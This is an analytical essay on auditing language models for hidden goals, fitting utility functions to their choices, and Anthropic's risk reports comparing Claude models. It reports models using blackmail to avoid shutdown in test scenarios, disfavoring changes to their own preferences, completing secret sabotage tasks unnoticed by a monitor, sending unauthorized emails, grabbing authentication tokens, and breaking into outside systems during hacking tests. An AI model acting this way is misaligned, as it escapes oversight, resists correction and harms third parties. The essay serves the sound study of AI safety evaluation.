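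The contrast suggests that some of the success comes from recovering the training text. A model that has read thousands of documents saying that it flatters people may reproduce one when asked to continue a document. A model that learned by example has no such text to reproduce, so the auditor has to infer the pattern from behavior, which is the problem inverse reinforcement learning addresses. Goals that emerge in ordinary training also come without a description, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be too easy to audit, because their narrow training leaves traces that more diffuse training might not.

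In one case, the auditor noticed the right behavior but attributed the wrong goal to it. A set of models became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditor was given summaries that described this directly, but misread it as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In another case, the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, and the models often confessed to misconduct they had no tendency to commit. The auditor pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22 percent.

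The outside standard in these experiments is the behavior that the researchers planted, but the models also inherited quirks from the model they were trained from. An auditor who reports a real and troubling inherited quirk gets no credit for it. Auditors also need only describe what a model does, so none of the 14 tasks requires them to distinguish a model whose goal is to flatter from one whose goal is accuracy but which overrates users' work. Researchers could build such a pair by training one model to flatter and giving another false beliefs about quality, but they would still have to check that the training had produced the intended difference.

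### Finding the goal and judging it

Whether a method recovers the goal a model actually has is a separate question from whether that goal is good, and experiments can confuse the two without anyone noticing. Joselowitz and colleagues report that their reconstructed rewards slightly outperformed the true reward at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones. A perfect reconstruction would have performed exactly as well as the true reward, errors included, so the better score shows that the reconstruction was imperfect.

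On one sentence from their tests, the two standards favor different reconstructions. The sentence tells someone to stop editing a web page and ends with an insult. The true reward function gave it a positive score, as it usually did for harmless text. The reconstruction from the smaller model reproduced this error by also scoring it positive, while the reconstruction from the larger model gave it a clearly negative score. Here the smaller model's reconstruction better matches the reward function the models had learned from, but the larger model's is better at judging toxic language.

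To check the first kind of success, researchers need to know the model's goal independently, from its training or its internal workings. To check the second, they need human labels, a written policy or some other view of what the model ought to do. The flattery planted in the *AuditBench* models shows the difference. The auditor reliably found it just by talking to the models, which is the first kind of success. But *AuditBench* defines the behavior as always flattering the user "in a sensible and appropriate way". Some users would call that a fault and others would call it good manners, and inferring the model's goal more accurately would not settle which of them is right.

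## Fitting a utility function to a language model's choices

One way to measure a language model's preferences is to have it choose between two outcomes, thousands of times with different pairs. This is more direct than inferring a hidden goal from whatever the model happens to do, as auditors must. If the choices are consistent enough, they can be summarized by what economists call a utility function, a list of numbers that are higher for the outcomes the model tends to pick. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a utility function to each of 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. They concluded that large models have value systems of their own and that some of the values are disturbing.

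### From forced choices to numbers

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labeled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, they generally asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. For each pair, this gave them the percentage of times the model picked one outcome over the other.

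Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about, so the researchers began with a random selection of pairs and fitted provisional utilities. They then concentrated on pairs whose provisional utilities were close and on outcomes they had seldom asked about.

The fitting method goes back to Thurstone's work of 1927 on comparative judgment, according to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applies it to models' views on teaching. A Thurstonian model gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². Every time a question comes up, each outcome's utility varies randomly around its mean, and the outcome with the higher value wins. If the variation is normal and independent, the probability that x beats y is

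P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 percent, Φ(1) is about 84 percent and Φ(2) about 98 percent.

As an example with invented numbers, let $1,000 have a mean utility of 0.2, a car 1.0 and $10,000 1.8, each with a variance of 0.32. The denominator is then √0.64, or 0.8. The model should pick $10,000 over the car 84 percent of the time, since (1.8 − 1.0)/0.8 = 1, and the car over $1,000 equally often. The same utilities imply that it will pick $10,000 over $1,000 about 98 percent of the time, even if that pair was never tested. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the observed percentages. The researchers then judge the fit by whether the utilities predict which outcome the model picks more often in pairs they held back.

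### Larger models and contested valuations

The fit improved steadily with model size and general ability. Larger models were also more decisive, and their choices formed fewer cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Choices made by tossing a coin would form a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities predict more than a model's choices between "A" and "B". When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Simple classifiers could also predict the utilities from a large model's internal activity. These results suggest that the "A" or "B" answers are not isolated quirks.

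The most contested results are the exchange rates between human lives. For each group of people, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N of them:

U(N) = a ln N + b

To find how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life, they set the two utilities equal and solve for N. If both curves have the same slope a, then

N = e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a)

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, the answer was roughly ten. The same method equated one atheist's life with about ten Christian lives and ranked GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

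These rates are sensitive to the slope, a. With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two values of b gives a rate of about 10 to 1. With a = 0.5, the same gap gives about 100 to 1. So if a model's choices respond only weakly to the number of lives, a modest difference between countries produces an extreme exchange rate. The researchers also calculated the rate from many separate choices, rather than observing GPT-4o agree to such a trade. They acknowledge that GPT-4o might deny favoring any country if asked outright.

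Larger models more strongly disfavored futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which could make them harder to correct. But they also gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power through coercion.

### A good fit and an acceptable ranking

Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are consistent, whether or not they are good, though the word can sound like praise. A second model that gave the opposite answer to every question would prefer the asteroid to the kayak, but it would be just as coherent. Its cycles would be just as rare, and reversing the sign of every mean utility would fit its choices exactly as well as the original utilities fit the first model's.

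Coherence has some value of its own, because someone with cyclical preferences may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. For this reason, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simpler version of the fit, with equal variances, to measure how consistently a model ranks 500 concepts. A model with a stable ranking should score 1 on one of the paper's measures, whatever the ranking is.

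Factual questions make it easier to see that consistent choices can be wrong. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies the same kind of fit to moral dilemmas and to questions about which of two American cities has more people. A model that always named the smaller city would fit perfectly and get every answer wrong. Census figures would reveal the error, but there are no equivalent figures for checking answers about what lives are worth.

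*Utility Engineering* calls the models' exchange rates between lives morally concerning, a verdict that came first from the researchers' own judgment. It makes sense if lives count equally regardless of nationality. Most readers probably agree with that principle, but it isn't in the choice data.

Their second standard was a simulated citizens' assembly, based on real assemblies in which a representative group of people discusses a disputed question. For each question, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta played six Americans whose ages, jobs, incomes and other details came from census records. Each simulated citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model to match the votes, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

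This is an outside standard for the smaller model, but a weak substitute for an assembly of people. The votes come from another language model from the same company, so they may share some of the smaller model's biases, and the procedure includes no discussion. The researchers also made political choices when they assigned the citizens to the two main parties at random and told the simulated Democrats to avoid far-left views and the simulated Republicans to avoid moderate ones. Someone who disagreed with those instructions could reasonably reject the target, even if the training worked well.

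A model's fitted weights can also be compared directly with people's. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, fitted a formula to what models would tell someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. The formula has weights for being informative, being kind, and how the speaker wants to come across. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights more than they had shifted people's in an earlier study. People in the earlier study who were trying to be both honest and kind might call a one-star cake "not amazing". Whether a model should do the same is still a matter of judgment.

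### Old utilities as the target for a new version

The training method doesn't depend on an assembly. For each question, it takes a target probability p that the first outcome is better and adjusts the model's own probability P to reduce the penalty

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The penalty is lowest when P equals p, wherever p comes from, so a developer could take p from the previous version of the model.

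Suppose the previous version chooses to save a Japanese person over an American 90 percent of the time. A new version that keeps the 90 percent rate gets a penalty of 0.33, while one that chooses each equally often gets 0.69. Training on the old utilities would therefore push the fairer model back toward the old bias. If the old utilities were used as a test instead, the improvement would be flagged as an error, just as the shop's stored fee test fails when someone corrects the code.

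The old utilities would still be useful for protecting values that somebody has already approved, such as a low rating of coercive power.

Comparing the new version with a competitor's model would be of limited help. Mazeika and colleagues found that different models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If so, agreement between two companies' models would be poor evidence that a valuation is acceptable.

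### Samuelson, Sen and the meaning of a choice

Economists have long disagreed about how much choices reveal about preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of consumer behavior on purchases, without assuming anything about the satisfaction behind them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. The theory requires only that she be consistent, which means she shouldn't later buy the second basket when she could have afforded the first.

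On this view, a fitted utility function is a compact description of a model's choices and needs no further justification. If GPT-4o consistently picks Japanese lives over American ones, that is its preference, and there is no further question of what it "really" values. But the utilities then describe only choices made under the test's conditions, so an evaluator can't use them to attribute a desire to the model. As with inferred reward functions, an evaluator also can't use them to tell a goal from a mistake.

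Amartya Sen objected that people sometimes choose against their own preferences. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since he got it. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, not because he wanted it. Sen calls this commitment, meaning that a person acts on a principle even when another option would leave them better off. If preference means whatever a person chooses, we can't describe such cases.

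Sen's objection may not fully apply to a language model, because it's unclear whether a model has any welfare to choose against, but a weaker version still holds. A model may pick a sick child over its own survival because training taught it the approved answer, while something else determines how it behaves on real tasks. The choice would then be a poor guide to its other behavior, and evaluators would need evidence from outside the questionnaire.

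Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for such evidence in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the Thurstonian fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of held-back choices on average. They then gave the same models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that ranked either high or low in that model's utilities.

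Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, since urging them to try harder produced the better text in 76.8 percent of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that an outcome motivates a model.

Their result is strong evidence against treating the utilities as general-purpose desires, though it has other possible explanations. The models may have preferences that don't affect their work, just as a conscientious translator works equally well for a charity she loves and one she dislikes. Sen would call this commitment rather than indifference. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. However, outcomes chosen to be harmful did lower the quality of the work, so the models were responding to the text about the sponsor,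 although training not to assist with harm could explain that effect. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available at the time.

Attaching a consequence to choices can also make them more informative. Mazeika and colleagues describe their data mainly as stated preferences, since nothing happens after the model answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then begin the one they had chosen. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. The models also tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't welcome. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", but it could also be tact. The effect was large enough to reduce an otherwise 50 percent chance of choosing such a question to about 14 percent.

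### Order, wording and the missing neutral option

Some models pick "A" whichever outcome it stands for. In one of Mazeika and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o chose "A" when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and again when they swapped the two. But in either order, it took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. They argue that always picking "A" is how GPT-4o expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders counts this as a 50 percent preference for each outcome, which improved the fit across many models.

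The car example is persuasive because the habit appears only near the point where the two outcomes might be equally attractive. The improved fit is weaker evidence, because averaging would also produce 50 percent if the question were too hard for the model and it defaulted to the first letter, which is different from rating the two outcomes equally.

Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, and placed questions after long passages of software code. For both GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. However, a correlation across varied outcomes depends heavily on large differences in utility, such as that between a kayak and an asteroid. It can stay high even if the smaller differences between nationalities change, and the exchange rates depend on those smaller differences.

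The basic question, which state of the world the model would prefer, also leaves unclear what happens to the people in the other option. A model might respond to the two rescues as pieces of news and favor the one in a country where it assumes that patients rarely get treatment. Its choice would then reflect an assumption about health care rather than how it values lives.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how a neutral option affects GPT-4o's comparisons of lives from 11 countries, presenting every pair in both orders. On a four-point scale without that option, the model favored some countries over others, much as in *Utility Engineering*. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

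Khan and colleagues conclude that the format of the question explains much of the inequality. They averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they didn't repeat the original analysis exactly, but the contrast is hard to dismiss. It fits their finding, across five models, that trivial changes such as reversing the order of the answers often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. They add that such evaluations can still be valid in particular circumstances.

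Treating order effects as a sign of indifference answers only part of this criticism. If GPT-4o had no leaning, its forced choices should average out to an even split across both orders of the options. They didn't, even in Khan and colleagues' own forced test. So GPT-4o seems to have some leaning that its answers don't show when it can decline to choose.

Neither format shows which answer better represents GPT-4o's values. Training may have taught the model to say that all lives are equal, in which case it would pick the neutral option whatever its leanings. A more revealing test would keep the neutral option but offer unequal numbers, such as ten people from one country and one from another. A model that values lives equally should then save the ten rather than pick the neutral option.

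The online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that the exchange rates come much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. He suggested that the two sets of results could represent quick and considered values. Preferring the considered values is another normative assumption, though a reasonable one for decisions about people's lives.

### More than one ordering

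Chawla and colleagues question whether a single utility function is the right summary of a model's choices. They had seven open models compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items of each kind. They varied the wording, order and labels, but the models' choices were still less consistent than a single ranking with random noise would predict.

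Their test relies on a rule about three items. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at a rate no lower than either of those. The rule holds if random noise affects every item equally, as Chawla and colleagues assume, but *Utility Engineering* allows each outcome its own variance. Say x and y have means of 1 and 0.5 and almost no variance, while z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Then x beats y nearly always but beats z only 69 percent of the time. This breaks the rule, although the means put the outcomes in a fixed order. Some of the inconsistencies could therefore fit the original Thurstonian model.

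A Thurstonian model cannot fit a cycle of preferences, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle when they asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b whom a runaway car should sacrifice. It chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

This is consistent with the very low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, which came from the largest models and from outcomes that often differ enormously. Chawla and colleagues used fairly small models and compared items of the same kind. A model can always rank an asteroid far below a kayak without ranking similar strangers in a stable order.

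Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings, much as a group of voters can produce a cycle even if no individual voter's preferences contain one. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number needed varied with the subject. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, predicting choices took only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. Chawla and colleagues describe the rankings as a way to predict behavior and do not claim that the model contains them as separate mechanisms.

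If they are right, comparing one fitted utility function per version could miss an important change. They found that two models' average rankings can agree even when the individual rankings behind them differ. A new version could likewise match the old one on average but not in its individual rankings, which matters because each user receives a single answer.

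## Anthropic's risk reports and comparison with earlier Claude models

A developer comparing a new language model with its predecessor can use both models' answers to the same questions, as well as what it knows about how the predecessor behaved once people were using it. Anthropic uses this knowledge of the predecessor's behavior in its published arguments that each new Claude model is safe enough to deploy.

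The argument first appeared in a *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic (2025) completed in October. Anthropic defines sabotage as misaligned actions (actions that conflict with the developer's intentions) that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant a hidden weakness in the company's software or quietly spoil the company's safety research. Flattery and cheating on programming tests fall outside the definition, so a low rating for sabotage risk doesn't mean that a model generally behaves well. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, because it didn't think it understood the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

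Part of the evidence was that Opus 4 resembled its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic called the differences moderate and thought them too small to cause a dramatic change in capabilities or style of reasoning. The public version of the report omits the company's estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4, so outsiders can't check this judgment.

Customers and Anthropic's own engineers had also used Sonnet 3.7 widely, and researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of dangerous aims. Anthropic knew of no incident that looked like a viable attempt at sabotage.

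Anthropic also tested Opus 4 directly, with more than a dozen techniques and hundreds of hours of human interaction. Testers found little evidence of hidden goals. But in extreme invented situations, Opus 4 sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down. This was rare, though more common than in earlier models. Testers would not have predicted the increase from Opus 4's resemblance to Sonnet 3.7 or from Sonnet 3.7's record.

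In one of the direct tests, SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and has to complete the harmful one without making a second model suspicious. When the models could reason in a hidden notepad, Opus 4 succeeded in 26 percent of attempts and Sonnet 3.7 in 16 percent. When the second model could read that reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 still succeeded in 11 percent of attempts, but Opus 4 never did, because it kept mentioning the secret task. Opus 4 was more capable of sabotage but worse at keeping its plans out of its reasoning, and a general judgment that the two models are similar leaves out both changes.

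### When an old report covers a new model

Anthropic wrote the pilot report so that it could also apply to later models. Small changes in the last stages of training can alter a model's behavior considerably, however, so the company listed 13 claims that have to stay true and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each. In condensed form, they are:

| What has to stay true | What would cast doubt on it |
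|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited any model in wide use | A newly trained model goes into wide use without at least a partial repeat of the audit |
| Anthropic knows of no further dangerous goals | A new audit produces new concerning findings |
| The audit would find dangerous goals | An experiment shows that a model can get past every method, or an audited model unexpectedly attempts something egregious |
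| The tests of concealment work | A new method cuts Opus 4's failure rate on a sabotage test by more than half |
| The new model has no abilities that defeat the audit | Reasoning improves by at least three months of early-2025 progress, or much of it moves out of readable text |
| The model isn't hiding its abilities | Scores on risky tasks peak early in training and then fall without explanation |
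| People can observe the model's behavior | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of a relevant use |
| People take part in critical safety research | The model does nearly all of it, and experts rarely review the work closely |
| Backdoors and theft of the model are difficult (two claims) | A comparable model manages either |
| No major government or rival developer relies heavily on Claude (two claims) | Credible reports that one does |
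| Progress is gradual | Training involves five times as much reinforcement learning, or an equivalent jump |

If one of these claims fails, the new model isn't necessarily dangerous, but the old argument no longer covers it without further investigation.

The audit condition works like a regression oracle. Anthropic expects its report to still cover a new model if a partial audit produces findings "qualitatively similar to (or less concerning than)" those for Opus 4. A successor that resorted to blackmail as often as Opus 4 did would meet this condition. This is defensible in a report about catastrophes, because Anthropic had already argued that Opus 4's known faults were unlikely to cause one. But any error in that argument would also affect the later models covered on the same basis.

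Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met the conditions. It expected the way it had built the model to preserve Opus 4's traits, and a lightweight audit, including SHADE-Arena and the blackmail scenarios, found no major new cause for concern. For six of the 13 claims, Anthropic's only argument was that nothing had changed with the new release. This argument is reasonable for claims about the model's surroundings, such as whether a government relies on Claude.

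Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were more likely to recognize that they were being tested. A model that behaves better whenever it recognizes a test can match Opus 4's audit results without matching its behavior in real use. Anthropic said covering these models would take at least minor revisions to the report.

A model can also fall outside the old report because it is better, just as the corrected delivery fee fails the shop's stored test. Anthropic was not aiming for similarity to Opus 4, and it describes both models as progress toward more robust alignment. It had also stopped a training practice that probably discouraged earlier models from revealing harmful plans in their reasoning.

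### What a record adds to a resemblance

Resemblance to an earlier model is reassuring only if there is reason to trust that model. Its record in use can provide that reason, because users put it into situations that no tester imagined, and many of them complain when it harms them.

Anthropic also uses the record as evidence against deception. If its training tended to produce models that behave well only in tests, Sonnet 3.7 should have behaved differently once it had good reason to conclude that its users were real. Anthropic saw no major change. The problems that appeared in use, such as writing code that satisfies a test without solving the task, had generally appeared in testing too.

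A short calculation shows what such a record is worth. Let p be the probability, before anyone uses the old model, that it has some dangerous tendency. Let d be the probability that the tendency, if it exists, would have come to light by now. If nothing has come to light, the probability for the old model falls from p to

q = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Let s be the probability that the new model takes after the old one in this respect. If it doesn't, the record tells us nothing about it, and we are back at p. The probability that the new model has the tendency is then

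sq + (1 − s)p

With p at 10 percent and d at 80 percent, a clean record lowers the probability of a fault in the old model to about 2 percent. For a new model, the probability is about 3 percent with s at 90 percent and about 6 percent with s at 50 percent. If d is only 20 percent, even the old model's probability stays above 8 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a clean record helps only if people would probably have noticed a fault (a high d) and the new model is probably like the old one (a high s).

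A much more capable model is less likely to resemble its predecessor and may also be better at hiding what it does. Anthropic concedes that a model with dangerous goals could decide that it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months. For such a model, the chance of detection d is close to zero, so a clean record is almost no evidence of safety. Anthropic replies that weaker models would probably have tried this first and visibly failed. That is plausible if capabilities grow in small steps, which is presumably why Anthropic lists gradual progress as a condition.

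The old model's record covers only what people did with that model, so it is also weaker evidence about how a new model will behave in new uses. Anthropic expected Opus 4 to have more access and wider use than Sonnet 3.7, but mostly in roles where it had already tried earlier models.

People can also overlook an existing fault. In initial tests, Opus 4 usually countered the claims of simulated users with delusions. A larger investigation after the release found that it did so less reliably in longer conversations when the user kept insisting. Anthropic reasonably treated this as irrelevant to sabotage. Still, it would have been wrong to count the model's first weeks in use as a clean record on delusions.

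### The ratings from February to August 2026

A developer's system card describes a new model and its test results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model's overall rate of misaligned behavior was about as low as that of its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Both models were tested directly, but the comparison doesn't show whether their similar rates are acceptable.

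An equal overall rate can also hide changes in the kinds of behavior it counts. Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and it was sometimes too eager when operating a computer, taking risky steps without asking. For example, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) describes rare cases in which the model sent unauthorized emails to finish a task. It also describes the model aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which work much like passwords, in trial use inside the company.

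Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6, published a few days after the system card, uses all three kinds of evidence. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities for the earlier model's record to be relevant. It also argues that people had used Opus 4.5 widely enough, including for important work, that a consistent dangerous goal would probably have produced warning signs. Its direct tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such a goal. Anthropic considers neither expectations based on earlier models nor the new tests sufficient alone. It rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and gave the same rating in the February *Risk Report*, which repeats the argument.

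Anthropic calls reasoning from earlier models "not a fully general form of argument". It works only if the predecessor had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs although many people were looking. Anthropic also acknowledges a gap in its direct tests, because Vending-Bench 2, which wasn't designed to test alignment, revealed some mildly concerning behavior that the main assessment would not have led the company to expect.

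In February, Anthropic slightly changed the conditions under which a risk report covers later models. It added a condition about the new model's ability to get around safeguards, and treated a score above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena as a clear cause for concern. It dropped the condition that no rival developer uses Claude at scale and said it expected some rivals to use Opus 4.6, though it still discussed that use as a possible route to harm. Anyone relying on an old report to cover a new model should therefore check whether the conditions have changed, as well as whether the model meets them.

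The argument was weaker for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) states that the capability gap between this model and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to the record of earlier models, though it still counted it as some evidence. It also had less confidence in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because the models in those experiments were much weaker than Mythos Preview.

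The direct tests suggested that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, yet the company rated its risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". These judgments are compatible because a more capable model with more freedom to act can do more damage with the same tendency. Both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview sometimes took concerning actions to get around an obstacle, but Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions.

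In June, Anthropic (2026) published a system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two configurations of one new model. The executive summary described the alignment risk as "low", but a later part of the document described it as "very low". On 25 June, the company changed the summary to "very low".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. It gives four separate arguments that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on direct assessment of the new ones, each support a rating of "unlikely". The other two, based on adversarial training experiments and on the training methods actually used, each support only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic concludes from the four arguments together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

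Several moderate arguments can support a strong conclusion if they don't all fail for the same reason. But Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, which would weaken both the record and the direct tests. Another is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger, which would weaken any inference from a predecessor.

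Anthropic now rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The ratings over these ten months were:

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
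| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | low |

The ratings measure slightly different things. The reports up to February concern sabotage that contributes to catastrophic outcomes, the April update refers to "significantly harmful outcomes", and the August report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. The trend is probably real, since Anthropic described two of the increases, but the labels are too imprecise to show how large it is.

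### Break-ins that came to light later

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to the real computer systems of three organizations during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

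Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes how the company found the incidents. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed another set of records, which staff discovered in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

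The order of events matters for judging the earlier comparisons:

| Comparison | Incidents that had occurred | Incidents Anthropic had disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| February: Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 | the one from January | none |
| 7 April: Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 | the one from January, possibly others | none |
| June: system card for Mythos 5 | the one from January, possibly others | none |
| 14 August: risk report | all four | three |

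Anthropic says it learned of the January incident only in August. It therefore can't have suppressed the incident in February or April, and it may have been sincere when it said it knew of no serious warning signs, though the evidence it was summarizing was incomplete.

The gap in the February comparison was in the direct tests. One of Anthropic's own test runs had ended in a real break-in, and the company didn't know this when it assessed the model the following month. The break-in involved an early version of the new model, so it doesn't contradict the record of Opus 4.5.

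By April, Opus 4.6 had become the predecessor, so the incident would have been relevant to its record. Readers of the April update would surely have wanted to know about it, since the update also reported that Mythos Preview shared Opus 4.6's tendency to get around obstacles. The incident would not strictly have spoiled the record, because it happened in a test of an early version and not in ordinary use. It also wouldn't have refuted Anthropic's main claim, that its past models had no consistent hidden goals, because a model can break into a stranger's computer merely because it pursues its task too aggressively.

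That habit was a shared fault, and Anthropic had already seen it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards had described both alignment problems. Direct tests had therefore revealed the tendencies, but nobody had noticed that these tendencies had already harmed outsiders.

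It is harder to decide whether the February report should have stopped covering later models after the incidents. One of the listed warning signs is an audited model attempting something "unexpected and egregiously misaligned" that substantially raises the risk of sabotage. Someone could argue that breaking into a target described as a simulation is not egregious, and that behavior already mentioned in a system card is not unexpected. The second argument is a weak basis for a safety standard, because it makes a fault less alarming the longer it has been documented.

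The misconfiguration is a mitigating circumstance, but it doesn't explain everything. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access.

The dates also make it unclear whether the higher August rating reflects the incidents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic published the assessment on 14 August but that it covers the period up to 15 July. The disclosure came between those dates.

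The incidents suggest that d in the earlier calculation was lower than it seemed, at least for harm done outside the company during tests. In February, Anthropic had written that it would expect to hear from affected users about many highly consequential incidents, even in settings it didn't monitor directly. In these cases, Anthropic found the break-ins through its own searches and then notified the organizations.

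Anthropic has since run a much wider search, which began with a scan of about 481 million records and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding no others after a search on this scale is much better evidence than not having heard of any. However, Claude carried out the closer review, so it might have overlooked behavior that both it and the models under review treat as normal.

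### Outside reviews and Anthropic's replies

Anthropic's training had put some pressure on the written reasoning of both Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7, which probably discouraged the models from disclosing harmful information there. Several of the tests relied on reading that reasoning, and comparing the two models could not have revealed the weakness because both had it. METR's questions about the pilot report exposed it. Anthropic acknowledged internal miscommunication about the practice, which became clear only when METR asked, and credits METR with speeding up some of the changes it then made.

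METR has since reviewed several of the reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. It concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's "very low" rating, in the February *Risk Report*, for the danger that AI could automate research.

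The review of the August report's misalignment section appeared on 20 October. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says it questions the method but affirms that the risk is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and did not change their conclusions.

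A reviewer who reads only the report can judge whether the record Anthropic describes supports the rating, but can't discover an incident the company has missed. The January break-in came to light because staff were gathering the underlying records for METR, which is a good argument for giving reviewers those records. Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators after it had engaged Jurkovic and colleagues, who therefore expect future reviews to have different terms.

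In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi writes that he found some of the August report's disclosures alarming. He was still moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them all. His reassurance depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst ones. Anthropic's openness is some evidence that it isn't, but outsiders can't confirm this from the report.

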